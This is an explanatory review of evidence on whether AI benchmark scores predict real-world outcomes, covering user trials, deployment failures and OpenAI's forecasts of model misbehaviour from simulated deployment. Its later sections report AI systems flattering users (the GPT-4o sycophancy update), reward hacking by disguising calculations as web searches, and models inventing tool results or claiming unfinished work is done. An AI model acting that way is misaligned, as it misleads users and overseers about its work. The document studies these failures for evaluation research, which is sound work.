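Participants often gave the models incomplete information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, well below their results when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding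 around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Participants were also hardly better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then named, 38.7% were correct.

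The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The models also dated from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using them would do better too.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

The team then checked whether scores on MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams, would have predicted these results. They used the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. The models mostly reached the 60% that a human candidate needs to pass, but their scores on the questions for each scenario were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did on that scenario. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

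The exam scores clearly overstated how often users would succeed. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence, because some scenarios had few matching questions. Tinnitus had only six, so one answer moved the score by 17 points, and that much noise makes a real correlation harder to detect. The trial also tested only three models, too few to show whether exam scores would rank models correctly for public use.

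Bean and colleagues also tested simulated users as a substitute for people. They told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so the simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop in score from the models alone to real participants. They chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, about the same as the models alone.

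The simulation was poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. If it had predicted this perfectly, a scenario on which simulated patients did 10 points better would also have been one on which people did 10 points better. Instead, people did only 2 to 3.3 points better at choosing the level of care, and about the same or slightly worse at naming conditions. The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten were right about the level of care or all ten were wrong.

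One model with one prompt simulated every patient, so a more varied set of simulated patients might do better. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose simulators that take account of a user's circumstances and goals. Evaluators would still need to check these simulators against results from real people. The electricity supplier's simulated customers, for example, might mention their prepayment meters far more often than real customers do.

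### Experienced developers

High benchmark scores may lead to time saved in software, where people can often check a model's work by running it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with 16 developers of large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI allowed. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

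The team estimated

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without) − 1

after adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take. The result was +19%, so the developers were slower when they could use AI. In an update from February 2026, METR (2026) gives the interval as +2% to +39%. Beforehand, the developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Machine-learning experts had predicted a saving of 38% and economists 39%.

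The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but such a score doesn't translate directly into time saved. Suppose a developer needs h minutes to do a task by hand, or c minutes to instruct a model and check its work. If the work is usable with probability p, and the developer otherwise starts again, the expected time with AI is

c + (1 − p)h

Trying a model first saves a developer time on average only if p is greater than c/h, where p is the chance that the model succeeds, c is the time spent trying it, and h is the time the task takes by hand. If p is 50% and c is 30 minutes, a developer who would need two hours by hand saves 30 minutes on average, while an expert who would need 40 minutes loses 10. A benchmark can estimate p, but c and h depend on the developer and the project.

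Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown among developers using AI and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the models' unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also said that the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, similar to what the supplier's clerks knew about prepayment meters. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

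METR began a larger study in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the earlier trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The study probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the true savings may well be larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

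Asking people how much AI helps them requires no control group, but it relies on their impressions, which were badly wrong in the 2025 trial. In a May 2026 survey, respondents told METR (2026) that AI had made them faster by a median factor of three and had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the change in value, possibly because they remembered the earlier trial.

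Other trials have found that AI saves time. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task of the kind they might do at work. Those with access to three AI features, all internal Google products from the summer of 2024, took about 21% less time, though the interval was wide. This result can't show that the tools helped as much as their scores suggested, because no benchmark score comes with a predicted time saving. The closest thing to a prediction is the experts' forecast for METR's trial. The 21% saving is only a little over half of what they forecast, but their forecast was for different tasks and later tools.

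### Code that maintainers would accept

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the developer trial. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). Researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none ready to use. Even the four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, mostly because they lacked documentation, proper formatting or tests of their own. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

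Benchmarks predicted this agent's performance quite well when success meant passing tests, but not when it meant producing code that a project could use. On METR's own tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time when the work would take a person about an hour. The agent's 38% test-passing rate on slightly longer tasks in unfamiliar projects is close to that.

METR's staff did that reviewing themselves. For a larger study, published in March 2026, METR (2026) hired four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The changes came from five models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written them.

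The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so some rejections reflect strictness or differences of opinion. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 points below their automated test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without it. The adjusted gap is less certain than its standard error implies, because METR treated the 68% as exact. With only 47 human changes, the maintainers' true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example anywhere from 62% down to 42%.

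Some rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem, while others worked but fell short of the project's standards. Models with similar test scores can differ in how well they meet standards such as readability. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, about as many as Claude Opus 4 with 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 63, but METR found that GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality.

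Acceptance also seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), so the trend is unclear.

Maintainers might also accept some of the code that the benchmark's overly strict tests reject. METR looked at failed changes for 27 tasks and found only one such case, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of 15%. More importantly, the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a change after review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and does not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

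### Novices in a biology laboratory

When a benchmark overstates a model's ability to help with something dangerous, the model is less of a threat than it appears. Models' high scores on biology benchmarks have worried governments and AI companies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of requests for help with practical laboratory problems.

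Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The researchers had chosen the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the virology test, and the models ran without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

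The main outcome was success at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with the models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut a beginner's chance of success by three quarters or made it more than two and a half times as high.

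This is weak evidence against even quite large effects. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with the models and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval. But far fewer beginners succeeded than they had predicted, and Hong and colleagues had also planned for much higher success rates. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

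Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Among participants with access to them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The group with access also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it needs confirmation.

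The participants' experience suggests some reasons why such high-scoring models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells helps more than reading about it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which a beginner may not recognise as wrong. Of the people with access to the models, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging people to use them more might not have changed much.

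Beginners seem to make use of far more of a model's ability when they work entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions and computer-based tasks in biology, with models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without models on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. An evaluator worried about misuse would therefore have been right to infer from high scores that a model would make beginners much more capable, at least at answering questions.

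Even so, the models often scored higher alone than with a novice, as they had in the Oxford trial. The study was also less strictly controlled than the laboratory one. Only ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without the models, and a few participants found some of the questions online. The two studies differ in their participants and measures as well as their tasks, so the physical work may not fully explain the contrast.

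### Using a trial to choose a system

These trials measure the effect of giving people access to a system, including people who use it badly or not at all. A company deciding whether to give its staff an assistant usually needs this measure, because it can't control how they will use the assistant. But the trials tested people only while they had the system. Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to test people again without it, because someone who works faster with an assistant may be losing the skill to notice its mistakes.

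To learn whether higher-scoring systems serve users better, researchers would have to randomly assign people to many models with different scores. The Oxford trial tested only three models, and the laboratory trial let participants switch freely between several. METR's code review compared five models, but those models wrote the code without users. The trials can therefore show that a particular score overstated the results people got, but they offer little evidence about whether the higher-scoring model is usually the better product.

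These trials also take a long time. The Oxford team finished collecting data in October 2024, and the journal published the results in February 2026. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks of laboratory work, then about six months to publish. By the time buyers read such a trial, they are often considering a newer model than the ones it tested. METR's experience also suggests that volunteers willing to work without a system may be hard to find once people depend on it.

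A company with its own customers can avoid some of these problems by comparing two assistants directly. Suppose the electricity supplier wants to know whether a new assistant gives more false confirmations than the old one, which gets 5 of its 20 daily prepayment requests wrong. The supplier could assign each request at random to one of the two assistants and have a clerk check the billing records the same day, so that nobody loses power. If the new assistant would get 9 in 20 wrong, the supplier would need about 90 requests per assistant, or nine days of requests in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

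## Case records of failures in deployed systems

When a system goes into use without a trial, people may discover its failures only later, through hospital records, court papers or user complaints. For each case below, it helps to know what the developer measured before release, what failed in use, who noticed, and whether a better benchmark could have shown the failure in advance.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

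Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that can damage organs, and prompt antibiotics save lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, built a model that rates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more set off an alert.

Epic tested its sepsis model on past records with a fixed scoring rule, much like a benchmark. The model was based on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

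In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model that hundreds of hospitals were already using. Across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, the model's AUC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, so there were about 38 alerts for each patient whom an alert might have helped.

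The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames Epic's definition of the outcome. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. Singh thinks this definition has little clinical use, though he doesn't think Epic's analysis was wrong.

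Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which of the model's predictions counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
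| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, an alert before treatment was no better than picking a patient at random. Part of the drop may be because earlier predictions use fewer laboratory results. Even so, a better test could have shown this failure before release by accounting for when doctors placed their orders, without data from new patients.

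Even a well-designed central test wouldn't have shown how well the Epic sepsis model would work at each hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external validations of the original model. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

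Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and the company's reported results for it have held up much better. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, and 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. The original model scored 0.65 to 0.84 in the same study. These figures leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that developed within an hour, before a blood count was available. Each site had also tuned the new model on data from its own past patients.

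A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms, because AUC doesn't reflect how rare sepsis is. Of every 1,000 encounters in the Michigan part of the study, about 41 involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of those, the model correctly flags 25, but it also flags 163 (17%) of the other 959, so only 13% of its alerts are right. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

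These figures don't measure whether alerts lead to faster treatment, and there is little evidence on that. The director of nursing at Epic, the model's vendor, told Healthcare IT News that one user, MetroHealth in Cleveland, gave antibiotics almost an hour sooner and that its patients lived longer (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports that doctors in one emergency department typically ordered antibiotics five minutes before the score reached 6, but this result is based on only 21 patients with sepsis.

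### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google built a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, from photographs of the back of the eye. Developers can test it on stored photographs, but a clinic has to take the photographs first. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. They found that social and physical conditions in the clinics affected the system's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience.

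A benchmark could include some of these conditions. If a dim room or a hurried nurse produces poor photographs, developers can collect photographs from clinics with these problems and count how many the system handles correctly. It is much harder to write a test item for the extra work that screening creates, or for how a patient responds to the result.

*From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter to readers of a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, concludes that the technology wasn't yet working well in production. That may be true, but interviews are better at showing why a system struggles than how often it does. Under the clinics' existing procedure, a nurse assessed each photograph before an ophthalmologist reviewed it, and Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they could do this. A system that does worse in a clinic than in the laboratory could still improve on the existing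 procedure.

Google's own researchers conducted and published this study. Beede recommends evaluating such systems in clinics before deploying them widely, according to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

### Whether benchmarks can establish clinical readiness

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI* that benchmarks should help developers find promising models but never justify deploying one. To justify deployment, they want other evidence, such as prospective studies, which follow a system's use with new patients. They say many top-scoring models have failed at clinical tasks that seemed closely related to the benchmark, while some with modest scores have meaningfully benefited patients.

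A model with a modest score, like the sepsis model, could help more patients than one with a higher score. Suppose a hospital already treats 80 of every 100 sepsis patients in time. One model flags 70 patients, all among those 80. Another flags only 30, but they include 15 of the 20 whom doctors would have missed. The second model would score much lower on a detection test but help many more patients.

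If models with modest scores often succeed in deployment, that is also a reason not to use benchmarks as a filter, because a hospital that shortlisted models by score would discard them. Mondal and Bhardwaj call good benchmark performance necessary but not sufficient for systems with serious consequences, and *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) takes a similar view, but the success of models with modest scores would mean that a high score isn't strictly necessary either.

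The version of *Position* on the conference's website claims instead that benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness". A hospital can learn a good deal from a score and still not know whether to deploy the model. Epic's figures for its second model were close to what other hospitals later measured, yet most of the alerts were still false. That result fits the website version's claim less well than the claim that scores can't establish readiness.

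*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks* attributes such failures to unstated assumptions, such as that users will ask clear questions, which they often didn't in the Oxford medical trial. It argues that no benchmark can verify some of these assumptions, such as that a substitute outcome tracks the real one. In the sepsis case, a better test on old records could have covered the timing of predictions, but a hospital can learn whether doctors act on an alert only by showing it to them.

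### Legal research tools

Vendors called some legal research tools hallucination-free, meaning free of invented or unsupported statements. Reynolds notes that they based this claim on the tools' design, since the tools search for real legal sources before answering. In a preregistered study, Magesh and colleagues later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Mondal and Bhardwaj give the figure as 33% for one product, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

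The vendors' claim didn't depend on a benchmark score, so a misleading score isn't to blame for this failure. Researchers found it by querying the tools and checking the answers, which the vendors could have done before release. The case is therefore better evidence for testing than against it. The percentages apply to the researchers' queries and may differ for a firm's own. The harm also depends on whether lawyers check the answers.

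In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers cited six nonexistent judicial opinions that ChatGPT had generated. They relied on its assurance that the opinions were real and didn't check adequately, and the court sanctioned them. A benchmark could easily test for this kind of error, since a program can look up whether a cited case exists. But it usually takes a lawyer to judge whether a real case supports the statement it is cited for.

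### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions, and reinforced anger and doubt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed and approved the update.

OpenAI had tested the model offline on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers there were studying related problems. The company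 decided to release the model because users liked it, despite the testers' unease.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test involved real users on their own tasks and still missed the failure. OpenAI judged the test partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also introduced as a reward in training. OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If users tend to approve of replies that agree with them, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and a test based on the same ratings counts this as an improvement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophantic models as exploiting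 quirks in the people who evaluate them. OpenAI also said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A benchmark could probably have caught the increase in sycophancy. This was a known kind of failure, which OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged. A tester could describe the same quarrel from each side in separate chats and ask who was right. A sycophantic model would tend to agree with whoever was asking, and the tester could compare how often the old and new versions did so. The comparison would have to use the finished update, because OpenAI thinks the problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

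*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* discusses what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A test score alone might not have stopped the release. The previous version presumably flattered users at times too, so OpenAI would have had to decide in advance how large an increase in flattery was unacceptable, and give that limit more weight than the favourable user ratings.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. The testers were right this time, but the account doesn't cover updates that worried testers and then caused no trouble. One correct hunch is weak evidence that testers' judgement should overrule measurements, given how often simple formulas have matched or beaten clinicians'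 judgement.

In July 2026, OpenAI also described failures of long-horizon agents, which work for extended periods with little supervision, that had appeared during internal use.

### The review of 28 cases

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which, they argue, good scores went with poor results. They call the gap "systematic", but they describe no search for cases and no rule for including them. They also give the total as 28, 25 and 24 in different parts of the paper, though the table has 28 entries.

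Some entries record serious problems in systems that people used or planned to use. IBM trained Watson for Oncology on a small number of invented patients and one institution's treatment preferences, and clinicians reportedly called some of its recommendations "unsafe and incorrect". SafeRent's tenant-screening score allegedly ignored housing vouchers, which cover about 73% of the rent on average. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to a five-year halt on automatic approve-or-decline recommendations for many voucher holders.

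Other entries aren't failures in deployment. One is an inference from research on human memory that AI summaries "plausibly" harm learning. Another is about false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care, which don't involve generative AI, the paper's subject. The entry on Epic's sepsis model reports a high or reasonable AUC in external validation, which contradicts both the study it cites and the paper's main text.

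The collection is more useful for the patterns it suggests. Mondal and Bhardwaj assign 20 of the cases to three patterns: a convenient measure is used in place of the outcome that matters, an average hides a group that does badly, or a short-term result is mistaken for a lasting one. Mental-health chatbots are an example of the third pattern. They reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but the evidence of benefit after longer periods is weak and mixed. A benchmark that scores single replies would miss this problem, however difficult its items were.

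### What a collection of failures leaves out

A single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that a good score guarantees good results. Cases also show how failures happen, and so which tests to write next. But like Scott's failed schemes, they can't show how often scores mislead. Suppose that companies deploy 200 systems, with these results:

| | Failed in use | Worked |
|---|---|---|
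| High benchmark score | 10 | 90 |
| Low benchmark score | 40 | 60 |

A list of high-scoring systems that failed cannot show how well benchmark scores predict failure. Suppose ten high scorers and 40 low scorers failed, out of equal numbers of each. The list of ten may look damning, even though high scorers failed only a quarter as often as low scorers. If only ten low scorers had failed, the score would have been useless for choosing a system, but the list would have been the same. Failure rates have to come from records that include the successes, or from measurements of misbehaviour in production traffic.

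Case records also tend to contain failures that are easy to find. The Michigan hospital had stored both the sepsis scores and the patients' outcomes, a court examined the citations, and about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. The electricity supplier's false confirmations might never appear in a case record, since a customer who loses power may blame the meter.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose that before deploying a system, an organisation should register what it expects to improve, for whom, and how it will measure the result. The outcomes would then go into a shared public database. If organisations registered every system before they knew how it would turn out, and still reported bad results, researchers could fill in all four cells of the table.

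## Forecasts of misbehaviour checked against production traffic

A developer can use logs from one model to forecast how often the next will misbehave, then count how often it does after release. OpenAI tried this on its GPT-5 series. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts with ChatGPT's later replies to users. The researchers graded random samples of conversations, most of which had no problems, so they could estimate failure rates, which can't be done from a collection of failures alone.

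### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
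4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and have a language model grade the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

Because the openings come from real users, the replay has roughly the task mix of the deployment.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour by replaying GPT-5.2's conversations. Eleven categories are content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by inventing a tool's results or claiming that unfinished work is done.

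The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. The team therefore made the new forecasts without having seen the outcomes, although GPT-5.4 was already in use. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Forecasts for the three releases were typically fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were about ten times as big.

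### Comparison with tests built from earlier failures

OpenAI already had a set of hard tests, called Challenging Prompts, made from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It reports the results in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. The tests cover nine of the prohibited kinds of content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

In 13 of the 27, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these and the hard tests in 7. Across all 27, the simulation was correct in 20 and the hard tests in 16.

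Much of this advantage comes from one category, extremism. No model failed any of the hard tests in that category, so the tests predicted no change at any of the three releases, and the study counts each of these ties as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of the 10 large changes and the tests on 7. Across all 24 remaining comparisons, the simulation was right on 17 and the tests on 16. Having tests that no model fails is a real weakness, but the other eight categories don't show a clear winner.

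Other accounts present the 12 out of 13 result as a general 92% success rate. The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the 92% to GPT-5.4, but for that model the simulation was right in 4 of 4 large changes and the tests were right in 2. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% figure directly after describing all 20 categories. The success rate for large changes across every category the team tracked was 84%.

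Hard tests overstate failure rates by design. GPT-5.4 produced harassment on 21% of the relevant prompts but in only 0.063% of real replies, about 330 times less often. To turn test results into forecasts, the team assumed for each category that

log(production rate) = a × log(test failure rate) + b

and chose a and b to fit the three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the line can go badly wrong. GPT-5.4 passed every test on non-violent crime, so the formula forecast 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

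The team scored each forecast by how probable it made the real outcome:

score = −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number that the grader flagged. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than the hard tests in 6 of the 9 categories, and its average advantage was just significant, with a p-value of 0.047. This result comes from revised forecasts. The forecasts that Williams and colleagues made before release gave a p-value of 0.13. The revised forecasts first gave 0.006, which rose to 0.047 when the team corrected a mistake in its calculations for the hard tests and the hard tests' forecasts improved. The team had already seen the outcomes by then, so it doesn't treat the result as confirmatory.

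### Comparison with assuming no change

A developer could also forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation did not beat this guess overall (p = 0.66). It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. These are some of the rates, per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
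| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning rejects | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For tool results, the simulation predicted the tripling almost exactly, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose by a fifth. These two results nearly cancel out in the overall score, and most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking.

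The simulation came closer to the actual rate than the no-change guess did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The first result is encouraging because large changes matter most to a developer. However, the developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much, so it can't use the simulation for those and last month's rates for the rest.

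Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across the three releases. This is less informative than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and real rates, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

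### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn training rewards in a way its designers didn't intend. The result may well be correct, so a benchmark that grades only final answers would give the model full credit. But a user might wrongly think the model had checked a source.

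Nobody had a test for this behaviour before it appeared. Williams and colleagues later audited GPT-5.1's simulated replies and say the audit would have found the behaviour before release, even though the model was continuing conversations that an older model had started. They regard this as limited evidence because it concerns only one fairly common behaviour.

GPT-5.4 was a harder case. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Even at the real rate, a tester who read 500 random replies would probably have seen no calculator hacking:

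(1 − 0.000352)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84

The tester would miss the misbehaviour 84% of the time, and would need about 8,500 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would presumably find it much sooner by asking arithmetic questions with the browser switched on, but only if they checked how the model got its answers.

The team found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. It had calculated that any behaviour more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 would almost certainly occur at least ten times in the sample. Its assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs that often is largely untested.

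### Where the errors came from

To find the source of its errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. The error in a forecast then splits into two parts:

forecast ÷ real rate = (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations ÷ real rate)

The first ratio reflects changes in what users ask. The second reflects differences between the simulation and the product, because the model and the conversations are the same in both. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from these differences. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

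Changes in traffic may be harder to fix. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

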